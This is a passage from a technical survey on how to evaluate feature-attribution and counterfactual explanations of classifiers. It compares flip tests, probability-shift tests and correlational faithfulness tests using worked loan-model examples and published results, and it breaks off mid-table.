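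Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. However, the way they count counterfactuals lowers some of the necessity scores. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce only one distinct counterfactual. If the search requests eight, the feature's necessity can't exceed 12.5 per cent, even if changing it always changes the class. The loan grade has six other values, so its limit is 75 per cent. Its necessity falls as the search requests more counterfactuals, and some of that fall must come from the counting.

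The count may also explain part of the odd hospital result. The urgency rating has several levels, while 200 of the 222 features record only whether a patient had a particular complaint. A rating can produce more distinct counterfactuals than a complaint even if both affect the prediction equally.

Their comparison with lower-ranked features is also uneven. On German-Credit, the features outside the top three had a necessity of almost 100 per cent, but all 17 of them could change together, while only one top feature could change at a time. Letting all of the top three change raised necessity, but it stayed below 100 per cent when the researchers generated more than one counterfactual per input.

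A weak counterfactual search can make a feature look more sufficient. On LendingClub, Wachter et al.'s method had trouble finding several distinct counterfactuals when the top feature was fixed, because it has no term that rewards diversity. The sufficiency formula counts each failure as evidence that the fixed feature kept the class from changing, so the top feature scored higher with this method than with DiCE, even though the model and attribution were the same.

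### Changing the class without the top feature

Even if these measurements were perfect, changing the class while the top-ranked feature stayed fixed would not show that the attribution was wrong. In the loan model, income has the largest contribution and the steepest slope, and both scores are exact. Yet raising debt by just over 1.8 produces a refusal while income stays fixed.

The next table gives exact values for the loan applicant, treating all feature values from −3 to 3 as equally likely.

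| Feature | Contribution | Causal necessity | Causal sufficiency | Can a search find a refusal with this feature fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.2 | 0.42 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Debt | +0.5 | 0.28 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Tenure | −0.4 | 0 | 0.51 | Yes |

When all three features vary, the model approves 57 per cent of applicants. Fixing income at the applicant's value raises this to 78 per cent, fixing debt raises it to 64 per cent, and fixing tenure lowers it to 51 per cent. Causal sufficiency in its original sense therefore matches the order and signs of the contributions.

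The search gives a different result because it only needs to find some refusals, however rare. It finds them whichever feature is fixed, so all three features get a sufficiency of 0. Even an applicant with the highest possible income, 3, would be refused with a debt of 3 and a tenure of −3, because the logit would be −0.1.

We should therefore expect exact attributions to have sufficiency scores near 0 whenever a model has several influential features. These scores show that a reader should not take "most important" to mean "decisive". Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues say that the differences between the two kinds of explanation are not a criticism of either.

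The same caution applies to their comparison of rankings. They scored each feature by how often it changed in the counterfactuals, then compared these scores with LIME's and SHAP's. On German-Credit, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two for 98 per cent of inputs. DiCE's scores correlated with LIME's or SHAP's at below 0.25, and the correlation could become negative as the number of counterfactuals grew.

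A two-feature model from their appendix shows how such a disagreement can arise without an error in the attribution. The model predicts class 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ 0.5, and the input has both features at 1. LIME scores the features 0.34 and 0.07, roughly in proportion to their weights. DiCE scores them 0.975 and 0.967, because almost all its counterfactuals change both. The class changes if x₁ falls by more than 0.11 or if x₂ falls by more than 0.5, but the DiCE scores miss this difference because they count how often each feature changes, not by how much.

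Some of the disagreements are unrelated to class changes. On the hospital data, LIME and SHAP scores were almost uncorrelated. LIME gave most importance to patients' complaints, SHAP to demographic features and DiCE to triage measurements. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues point out that someone who checked the model's fairness with LIME alone might conclude that demographic features mattered little, even though changing them could alter the prediction.

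### Necessity and sufficiency in oil exploration

Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, apply these ideas to classifiers that predict whether drilling at a site will find oil or gas. Their data describe more than 200 drilled sites using 35 attributes, including experts' ratings of seismic signs. They argue that DiCE is slow and unreliable on sparse data with many features, so they do not search for counterfactuals.

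To measure necessity, they give one feature a series of other values and count how often the class changes. To measure sufficiency, they copy a feature's value from a site in the target class to sites in the other class and count how many switch. This tests whether a value can bring about a class, whereas the sufficiency measure that Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues use tests whether the value can preserve it.

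Chowdhury and colleagues expected necessity and sufficiency to fall from the first-ranked feature to the second and third. The second-ranked feature had higher necessity than the first for a naive Bayes classifier and a voting classifier, under both LIME and SHAP. The random forest gave the expected order for both methods. SHAP's rankings did well on sufficiency for all four models.

The two failures are less independent than they look, because naive Bayes has five of the seven votes in the voting classifier, which combines three models. A larger problem is that Chowdhury and colleagues average each feature's necessity over all sites before matching it with the feature's rank at a particular site. An explanation that ranked the same generally influential feature first at every site would score well, even at sites where that feature had no effect on the prediction.

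### Measuring the distance to a class change

Removal tests reveal little when the class stays the same. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid removal and use small adversarial perturbations, which are edits designed to change the class. The score of a feature set S depends on how large the edit has to be:

distance(S) = size of the smallest edit that changes the class and alters only features in S

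If S contains the important features, this distance should be short, and the distance for all the other features should be long. Here are the straight-line distances for the loan applicant.

| Selected feature | Changing only this feature | Changing only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Debt | 1.80 | 1.42 |
| Tenure | Out of range | 1.15 |

Income is the best choice on both counts, and the test finds this even though no reset to the mean could change the applicant's class. But the distances depend on the slopes, so the test can penalise correct contributions. For example, for the applicant with an income of 0.1, income has the smallest contribution but also the shortest distance to a refusal.

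Hsieh and colleagues also create explanations by optimising this measure. According to *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), their method, Greedy-AS, searches for the features to include. Its explanations should score well on the measure they were optimised for, so judging them fairly requires a different test.

CLEAR, a method by White and d'Avila Garcez, checks the size of the scores as well as their order. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) describes how it finds the value of a single feature at which the class changes while the other features stay the same. One example is a loan applicant who would have succeeded with a salary of $35,000, which is $3,000 more than he earned. CLEAR also fits a regression to the model's behaviour near the input and calculates where the regression puts the same boundary. The comparison gives

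fidelity error = |estimated change − actual change|

If the regression implied that the applicant needed $4,000 more, its fidelity error would be $1,000.

For our loan applicant, the slope of the logit correctly predicts that income must fall by 1.8/1.2 = 1.5 to change the class. The slope of the probability is also correct at the input, but it predicts the wrong boundary. Income has a slope of 0.146 on this scale, and the probability must fall by 0.358 to reach 0.5, so the predicted change is 2.45 and the fidelity error is 0.95. The probability curve gets steeper on the way to the threshold, so a linear explanation of the probability can be accurate close to the input and still misplace the class change. CLEAR offers logistic regression as an option, which would remove the error in this case.

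The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that CLEAR's regressions had significantly higher fidelity than LIME's in five case studies. However, CLEAR has an advantage over LIME in this comparison, because it gives the boundary points extra weight when it fits the regression and then uses the same points to calculate the error.

### Using an attribution to guide a search

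An attribution can also help to find a counterfactual. Ramon and colleagues developed two methods for this, LIME-C and SHAP-C, which start from LIME and SHAP scores. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes LIME-C as a combination of LIME and Martens and Provost's evidence-removal search. LIME-C uses LIME's linear weights to decide the order in which to remove features, and uses the original model to check whether the class has changed.

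The number of features removed is the same k that the flip fraction uses, so one procedure gives both a counterfactual and a score for the ranking. A poor ranking can make the counterfactual larger than necessary. For the applicant with a tenure of −3, an attribution that wrongly ranked debt above income would lead the procedure to remove both features, although removing income alone would produce a refusal.

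*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method that asks a language model to rewrite a text so that a separate classifier changes its prediction. If the rewrite fails, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback can be a list of the words with the highest attribution scores, containing at least ten words or a tenth of the text.

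To test whether the attribution helps, Wang and colleagues also gave the language model the lowest-scoring words, random words or no feedback. The table shows their published results for one language model, averaged over four tasks: rewriting film reviews, news articles, the premise of a sentence pair, and the hypothesis of a sentence pair. AttnLRP is an attribution method that traces a prediction back through a transformer's layers.

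| Attribution method | Class changed, highest-scoring words | Class changed, lowest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| AttnLRP | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| Gradient × input | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| LIME | 74.8% | 75.1% |

Random words changed the class 80.0 per cent of the time on average, more than any of the four attribution methods. Their lead comes from the premises, where they changed the class 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.4 per cent for the best attribution method. With no feedback, the average was 74.8 per cent, the same as for LIME's highest-scoring words.

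Wang and colleagues write that pointing to the most important words consistently works better than pointing to the least important, with an average gain of 1.09 per cent. But the highest-scoring words did better in only nine of the 16 comparisons, worse in six and equally well in one. Gradient × input was the only method whose highest-scoring words did better on all four tasks.

These results are weak evidence of whether the attributions are right, because the language model doesn't restrict its edits to the words it receives. Wang and colleagues note that it often rephrases whole sentences. Even without feedback, it changed the class of 96 per cent of film reviews, so an attribution could raise that figure only slightly. The flip rate also counts a change to any other class, even though iFlip is meant to produce a particular one. In one example, the prediction was supposed to change from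 "neutral" to "contradiction" but became "entailment".

The size of the edits is somewhat better evidence for the attributions. The highest-scoring words led to about 11 per cent fewer edits than the lowest-scoring words.

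## When the two kinds of test disagree

A probability-shift test and a flip test can disagree about the same edit, because a large shift in probability can leave the class unchanged and a tiny one can change it. An attribution can therefore pass one test and fail the other even if all its scores are exact.

### The distance to the threshold

Suppose two applicants, A and B, both have average tenure. A has an income of 1.25 and a debt of −2, and B has an income of −0.5 and a debt of −0.2. Debt has the highest contribution for both. The table shows the effect of returning debt to its mean.

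| Applicant | Contribution of debt | Logit | Probability of approval | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 4.0 to 2.0 | 0.982 to 0.881 | stays "approve" |
| B | +0.2 | 0.1 to −0.1 | 0.525 to 0.475 | becomes "refuse" |

Debt contributes ten times as much to A's logit as to B's, and resetting it lowers A's probability twice as much as B's, but only B's class changes. A flip test that removes the top feature would therefore pass B's attribution and fail A's, even though both logits fall by exactly the amount that the attribution assigns to debt.

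In an additive model, removing a feature with contribution c turns an approval into a refusal when

c > L − t

where L is the applicant's logit and t is the logit at the decision threshold. The difference L − t is 4.0 for A and 0.1 for B. A dataset with many borderline predictions will therefore produce a higher flip rate than one with many confident predictions, even if the attributions are equally accurate.

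The flip test can also miss a serious error. If an attribution gave B's debt a contribution of +5 instead of +0.2, debt would still rank first and resetting it would still change the class, but the squared error under infidelity would be 23. For A, no set of resets produces a refusal, so every ranking gets the same flip score, even one that ranks tenure first when tenure contributes nothing.

### More than two classes

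With three or more classes, an evaluator can measure the shift across all of them using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities.

| Probabilities before | Probabilities after | Total variation distance | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.25 | 0.04 | first to second |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40 | stays first |
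| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.10 | first to second |

The edit in the middle row shifts ten times as much probability as the edit in the top row, but it doesn't change the predicted class. In the bottom row, the predicted class changes even though the original class keeps its probability of 0.40. Comprehensiveness would be zero for that edit because it measures only the change in the original class's probability, but the total variation distance would be above zero.

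With more classes, the probabilities can also shift further without changing the most probable class. With K classes, the most probable class has a probability of at least 1/K, so two sets of probabilities with the same most probable class can be at most 1 − 1/K apart. This limit is 0.5 for two classes, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five.

### When both tests miss a feature

The two tests can also give the same misleading result. Suppose a classifier gives a review a logit of 2 for "negative" if it contains "awful", "dreadful" or both, and a logit of −2 if it contains neither. It therefore gives a review with both words a 0.881 probability of being negative. Deleting either word alone changes neither the probability nor the class, so each word seems irrelevant on both tests. Deleting both words lowers the probability to 0.119 and changes the class.

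SHAP would assign 2 logits to each word if the baseline is a review without either word. Those contributions are exact, but they would fail both tests if the evaluator deleted only one word at a time. Measuring the logit instead of the probability would help if the probability were saturated, but it wouldn't help here because deleting one word doesn't change the logit either.

### Moving the threshold

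The original loan applicant has a 0.858 probability of approval, and resetting debt lowers it to 0.786. The class stays the same if the threshold is 0.5 but changes if it is 0.8. At both thresholds, the contribution of debt is +0.5 and the probability shift is 0.072.

The table lists the smallest sets of features whose reset changes the decision at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Original decision | Resets that change it |
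|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Approve | None |
| 0.6 | Approve | Income and debt together |
| 0.7 | Approve | Income |
| 0.8 | Approve | Income alone, or debt alone |
| 0.88 | Refuse | Tenure |

At a threshold of 0.88, the bank refuses the applicant, but resetting tenure raises the probability to 0.900 and reverses the decision. Tenure's contribution is negative and the smallest of the three. An evaluator who still removed features in the order income, debt, tenure would never see the class change. To test the refusal, the evaluator has to reverse the signs of the scores, which puts tenure first.

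### Explaining a score and explaining a decision

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that importance weights (their term for attribution scores) explain a model's score but not the decision a system makes with it. A feature with a large weight may have no effect on the decision, while one with a small weight may affect it.

In one of their examples, a system refuses an applicant credit, and an attribution ranks annual income and loan amount as the two most important features. The applicant still doesn't know whether changing one of them would have been enough, whether both had to change, or whether the system would have refused credit even then. In the loan model, each of these answers is right at one of the thresholds in the table above, even though the list of scores is the same.

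For the loan model, a reader who has the feature contributions needs only the average applicant's logit of 0.5 and the threshold to work out whether leaving out a contribution changes the predicted class. The reader adds the remaining contributions to 0.5 and checks which side of the threshold the total falls on. This calculation fails when features interact.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues claim that weights are also insufficient when calculated for the decision itself. We can check this by having the loan model output 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse", then calculating SHAP scores with absent features set to their means.

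| Threshold | Income | Debt | Tenure | Does resetting debt alone change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.17 | Yes |

The scores are identical at both thresholds, so they can't show whether the decision depends on debt alone. This supports the claim even for a very simple model.

A decision can also depend on more than a classifier's probability. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a company that multiplies a customer's probability of buying by the expected size of the purchase to decide who gets a promotion. Suppose one customer has a 10 per cent chance of spending £200 and another has a 40 per cent chance of spending £30. Their expected spending is £20 and £12. If the company contacts only customers whose expected spending is at least £15, it will choose the one who is less likely to buy. An attribution for the probability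 of buying would leave out the main reason for that choice, which is the size of the purchase.

They propose explaining decisions by extending Martens and Provost's search for words to other kinds of data and to systems with several models. They add that their argument doesn't condemn attribution methods, because those methods weren't designed to explain decisions. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, repeat the distinction, writing that LIME and SHAP explain a numerical score rather than a predicted class. They cite the 2020 paper for the argument, so their statement isn't independent evidence for it.

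The argument is persuasive about what an applicant can learn from a list of scores. But a score can fail the flip test and still be correct, as applicant A's exact contributions show.

### The evidence that a class change leaves out

Tests that record only class changes discard most of the model's response. With a threshold of 0.5, a flip test gives the same result for all seven possible sets of resets to the original loan applicant, so it can't distinguish the exact contributions from random scores. The probabilities after the resets are all different, so a test such as infidelity can distinguish them. A flip test would also have missed LIME's wrong sign in the banknote case, where the class was "fake" before and after both edits.

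Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that if only class changes matter, an edit that raises a class's probability from 49 to 51 per cent counts as relevant. An edit that raises it from 1 to 49 per cent does not, although the shift is 24 times as large.

Their target is the Counterfactual Test, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. It grades explanations that a language model writes in ordinary sentences. These explanations mention or omit a word rather than giving it a numeric score.

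The class-flipping test inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the predicted class changes, the word must have affected the prediction, so the test counts the new explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the word. Insertions that leave the class unchanged don't affect the result.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, a follow-up by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), includes a clear example of a failed explanation. The researchers gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. The model gave a 99.8 per cent probability that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave a 93.8 per cent probability that he was outdoors. Its explanation mentioned the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

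The Counterfactual Test ignores the size of the shift. A model can also get a perfect result by copying the whole input into its explanation, because the copy will always include the inserted word, even though it doesn't show which words mattered.

### Comparing mentions with the size of the shift

To fix both problems, Siegel and colleagues propose the Correlational Counterfactual Test. It includes every insertion, measures its effect by the total variation distance (TVD), and calculates the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. If m is the share of insertions that the explanations mention,

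CCT = (mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / (standard deviation of TVD) × √(m(1 − m))

The result lies between −1 and 1. A positive value means the explanations tend to mention the words that had larger effects. Copying the whole input into the explanation no longer helps, because if every word is mentioned, mentions don't vary and so can't correlate with the shifts.

Here are nine of the example insertions that Siegel and colleagues print. In each example, the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

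| Inserted word | Total variation distance | Class changes? | Explanation mentions it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| takeout | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| joyous | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| gloriously | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| corrupt | 0.07 | No | No |
| badly | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| prominent | 0.02 | No | No |
| shaky | 0.02 | No | No |
| deliriously | 0.01 | No | No |
| wholesome | 0.00 | No | No |

The Counterfactual Test uses only "takeout" and "joyous", and it finds no unfaithfulness because the explanations mention both. The correlational test uses all nine words. The mean distance is 0.46 for the words mentioned and 0.02 for the others, and the correlation is 0.67. Mentioning "gloriously" barely affects the correlation, but mentioning "badly" lowers it because that word hardly moved the prediction.

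Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Besides e-SNLI, the source of the sentence pairs above, they used ECQA, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers, and ComVE, in which the model must pick which of two sentences violates common sense. Each prompt contained 20 worked examples with explanations written by people. The models gave their explanations either before or after their answers.

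The researchers inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They chose four positions in each input and tried 20 words at each, then used another language model to select the 20 per cent of insertions that made the most sense. The table gives the results for the largest model when it answered first.

| Dataset | Class-changing words that the explanation omits (low is better) | Correlational test (high is better) |
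|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA looks best on the Counterfactual Test and worst on the correlational test. It had the lowest omission rate of the three datasets for all three models, whether they explained before or after answering. Its correlation never exceeded 0.083 and was the lowest in four of the six combinations of model and explanation order.

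The reason seems to be the length of the explanations. The models imitated ECQA's explanations, which justify the right answer and refute the wrong ones, and they often repeated large parts of the question. They mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had affected the answer, so the low omission rate doesn't show that the explanations identified the words that mattered.

### How much the probabilities add

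Unlike the Counterfactual Test, the correlational test measures the size of each shift and compares influential words with uninfluential ones. Either difference could explain why the two tests give different results on ECQA.

The follow-up separates them with phi-CCT, a simpler test that measures the correlation between whether the class changes and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, so it needs no probabilities. For the nine insertions above, phi-CCT is 0.60, close to the full test's 0.67.

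Siegel and colleagues compared the tests on 75 language models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions per dataset. Across the combinations of model, dataset and prompt, phi-CCT explained 92 per cent of the variance in the full correlational test, while the original Counterfactual Test explained only 9 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from including the insertions that left the class unchanged, and the probabilities added much less than the first paper's title suggests.

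This result applies to averages over many insertions. For a single insertion, phi-CCT still counts a shift from 1 to 49 per cent as no effect. The result may also depend on the edits used. Most of the random insertions barely moved the probabilities, and medium-sized shifts were even rarer when the models explained before answering. Recording only class changes would probably lose more information on data with many medium-sized shifts. Neither paper tests numeric attributions, so it is unknown whether a similar correlation would work as well for them.

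Both correlational tests are sensitive to how often the class changes. Let T be the share of class-changing words that the explanations mention, F the share of other words that they mention, and k the number of class-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Siegel and colleagues show that

phi-CCT = √k × (T − F) / √((Tk + F) × ((1 − T)k + 1 − F))

On ComVE, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed the class predicted by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The next table compares two hypothetical explanation styles using that rate.

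| Style | T | F | phi-CCT if half of insertions change the class | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Brief | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The detailed style does better than the brief one when class changes are common and worse when they are rare, even though neither style has changed. When few insertions change the class, unnecessary mentions outnumber useful ones and have the most influence on the correlation. This matches the experiments, in which both tests gave higher scores to more concise explanations.

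Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, F-AUROC. They ask a model for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot T against F for each. The area under the resulting curve runs from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't depend on how common class changes are. Within each family, larger models scored higher. F-AUROC solves the problem of rare class changes, but it still uses a class change as the only sign that a word mattered, so the arbitrary distinction between 49 and 51 per cent remains.

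### Faithfulness or self-consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. The tests compare only a model's outputs, its answers and its explanations, and a model could produce the two by different internal processes and still make them match.

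Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged a limitation of the Counterfactual Test. An inserted word may make the model rely on a different part of the input. An explanation that mentions that part but not the inserted word could then be accurate but would still fail the test.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two to check whether the model drew on the same words for both. But SHAP estimates contributions by masking words and observing the outputs, so CC-SHAP doesn't examine the model's internal processes either. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that it also measures self-consistency. When they compared several tests on 11 language models and five tasks, CC-SHAP agreed most closely with the Counterfactual Test.

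Siegel and colleagues reply that an edit does reveal something about how the model reasons. If inserting a word changes the output, the model depends on that word in that context, and a test can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. One method searched a model's internal activity for knowledge that contradicted its answers, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features.

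The reply is convincing for claims about which inputs affect the output. It doesn't answer the objection for an explanation that describes a sequence of reasoning steps, because a model could depend on the right word but use it differently from how the explanation describes. The objection matters less for a numeric attribution, because a contribution or a slope is a claim about how the output depends on the input, and edits can test that directly.

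### Two comparisons from 2026

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) studied attributions for language models that generate text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For their deletion and insertion curves, they removed or restored 5 per cent of the tokens at each step and recorded how often the class changed. They considered this more robust than recording how far the probability moved.

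They expected this choice to affect Value Zeroing, a method that scores a token by the effect of setting its internal representation to zero. They argue that, in theory, Value Zeroing should do best if the test measures changes in probability, because the method also measures those changes. It may lose this advantage if the test counts only class changes.

The results partly fit that expectation. With a Llama model, Value Zeroing had the highest average deletion score. With a Mistral model, it came second to raw attention on deletion, and five other methods did better on insertion. However, Huang and Chan don't report the same curves using probabilities, so the results can't show that counting class changes caused the difference. The theoretical claim is also doubtful because Value Zeroing measures tokens one at a time, while a deletion curve removes them together. When tokens interact, accurate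 single-token effects may not give the best order.

Huang and Chan's main test, π-Soft-NC, measures the shift in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It removes tokens at random, favoring those with higher scores, and adjusts the scores so that the expected share removed is the same for every attribution method. The table compares the two tests for the Llama model, averaged over two sets of film reviews and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Grad-ELLM is their proposed attribution method.

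| Method | Deletion by class change (high is better) | π-Soft-NC (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.760 |
| Raw attention | 0.276 | 0.768 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 1.050 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 | 0.979 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.871 |

Value Zeroing and raw attention do best on the class-change test but worse than random scores on π-Soft-NC. Most of this reversal comes from BoolQ, where the π-Soft-NC values are several times larger than on the film reviews. The two tests also remove tokens differently, so their disagreement is only weak evidence about whether to measure changes in class or in probability.

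Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, compares the two measures more directly by applying both to the same edits. The models plan delivery routes by repeatedly choosing the next location, so a changed choice replaces a changed class. Afifi used gradients to find the most important location, altered its data, and recorded whether the choice changed and how far the log-probability of the original choice fell. As a control, he repeated the test on copies of the models with random weights.

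| Model type | Choice changes, trained | Choice changes, random weights | Fall in log-probability, trained | Fall in log-probability, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 47% | 27% | 6.18 | 0.01 |
| Graph network | 49% | 12% | 7.65 | −0.32 |
| Graph network with specialised parts | 47% | 14% | 7.28 | −0.40 |

The trained models changed their choice 1.7 to 4.2 times as often as the random ones. The two groups differed much more in how far the log-probability fell. A fall of 6.18 divides the probability by about 480, whereas a fall of 0.01 lowers it by about 1 per cent.

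Afifi takes the attention model's 27 per cent as a sign that its attributions partly reflect the network's design rather than what it learned. Near-ties could also explain the figure. A model with random weights may give many locations similar probabilities, so a tiny shift can change which comes first, as it did for applicant B. The almost unchanged log-probability fits this explanation, but Afifi doesn't report how close the probabilities were.

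The measures also give conflicting results on whether editing more locations has a larger effect. In all six trained variants, editing the top three locations changed the choice slightly more often than editing only the top one, but lowered the log-probability less. In the highest-scoring variant, the share of changed choices rose from 51.8 to 53.7 per cent, while the fall in log-probability shrank from 8.01 to 5.40.

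## What can make either test give a wrong verdict

Probability-shift tests and flip tests both depend on how the model responds to an edited input. Many edits create an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the model's training data. The model still returns a probability and a class for it, but these may have little to do with the original prediction.

### Edits unlike the training data

Deleting words can leave text that nobody would write, and greying out pixels leaves holes that no photograph has. In tabular data, changing one of two correlated features can produce a 20-year-old applicant with a senior manager's income.

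Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent when they replaced a random 90 per cent of each image's pixels with the average colour. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so the original model failed mainly because it had never seen such images. Its deletion curve would fall steeply even if an attribution ranked the pixels at random.

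The pattern of the removed pixels also affects the score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) separates the effect of isolating pixels from that of losing their information, and finds that both lower the prediction. An attribution that scatters its top pixels across the image might therefore score better than one that concentrates them on an object.

For tabular data, *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) describes credit models trained on data in which age and income rise together. One model uses only income, another uses only age, and a third uses a mixture of the two, but all three make nearly the same predictions on the data. The next table gives a simple version in which every real applicant's age and income have the same standardised value. The last model in the table is an addition to the paper's example.

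| Logit | Applicant with both at 1 | Income reset to 0 | Both reset to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × income | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × age | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 × income + 0.6 × age | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.2 × income + 5 × (income − age)² | 1.2 | 5.0 | 0 |

All four models give the same output for every real applicant. In the last model, the squared term is zero unless an edit separates age from income. With the average applicant as the baseline, SHAP attributes 1.2 to income and 0 to age. Resetting income should therefore lower the probability of approval, but the probability rises from 0.769 to 0.993. With a threshold of 0.9, the edit would also turn a refusal into an approval. Both changes come from the squared term, which added nothing to the applicant's original logit.

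Sen and colleagues prove that training does little to control how a model classifies unrealistic edits. They measure a feature's influence by how often the class changes when the feature takes a random value from its own distribution. Suppose 40 per cent of these edits move an ordinary applicant into a region that holds at most 1 per cent of the real data. Then for any model that ignores the feature, there is another that agrees with it on at least 99 per cent of real applicants but changes class on at least 20 per cent of the edits.

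Unusual edits can still be useful. Resetting income alone is the only edit in the table that distinguishes the income model from the age model, and a bank that isn't allowed to use age needs to know which model it has. Sen and colleagues therefore keep the unusual inputs, ask an expert to label them, and add them to the training data. They prove that if two models usually agree on both the real and the edited inputs, they must have similar influences.

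### Removing words from text

Hooker and colleagues argue that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because the edit removed information or because the edited input was unlike the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) find this argument too weak. They argue that for a single trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the prediction, and that a model trained on inputs like the edited one would be a different model.

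Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an attribution to describe what the model learned from its data. But the training data do not determine how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs, so the response depends partly on accidents such as the random initial weights. They call explanations that rely on such responses "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. Hase and colleagues apply the same criticism to tests of explanations.

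In their example, someone trains the language model BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then removes a word by replacing it with a mask, a placeholder. Every edited input is then the same single mask, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and gives the mask 0.90. Removing "superb" then lowers the probability by only 0.05. With another random seed, the model might give the mask 0.10, so the drop would be 0.85 and the class would change. The results of both kinds of test would therefore depend on the seed.

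This is a strong argument against presenting the scores as a summary of what the model learned. It matters less to an auditor who wants to know how the model will behave, since the model may receive unusual inputs once deployed.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a word:

- stopping the rest of the network from attending to it;
- replacing it with the mask;
- cutting it out and closing the gap;
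- setting the numbers that represent it to zero;
- averaging the predictions over plausible replacements from a language model.

They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each on SNLI sentence pairs and SST-2 film reviews. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the words, removing the same words for every method. They took higher accuracy as a sign that the edited text was closer to the model's training data.

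Blocking attention and using the mask worked best. The better of these beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 percentage points for RoBERTa on SNLI. Setting the numbers to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask for BERT on SST-2. Averaging over plausible replacements, which was meant to keep the text realistic, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy may be an unfair measure of that method, because a plausible new word can change a sentence's meaning and make its original label wrong.

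One remedy is to train the model on edited texts so that they are familiar to it. In Counterfactual Training, the model sees each training text twice, once in full and once with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed at random, and learns the same label for both. This improved accuracy on edited texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal methods, but accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Because the method changes how the model is trained, it can't help an evaluator who has to test an existing model.

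The next table shows how the results of two tests changed, in percentage points of probability. Anchors looks for words that almost always preserve the prediction. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best test score.

| Dataset and method | ERASER sufficiency, standard (low is better) | ERASER sufficiency, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, standard (high is better) | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
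|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
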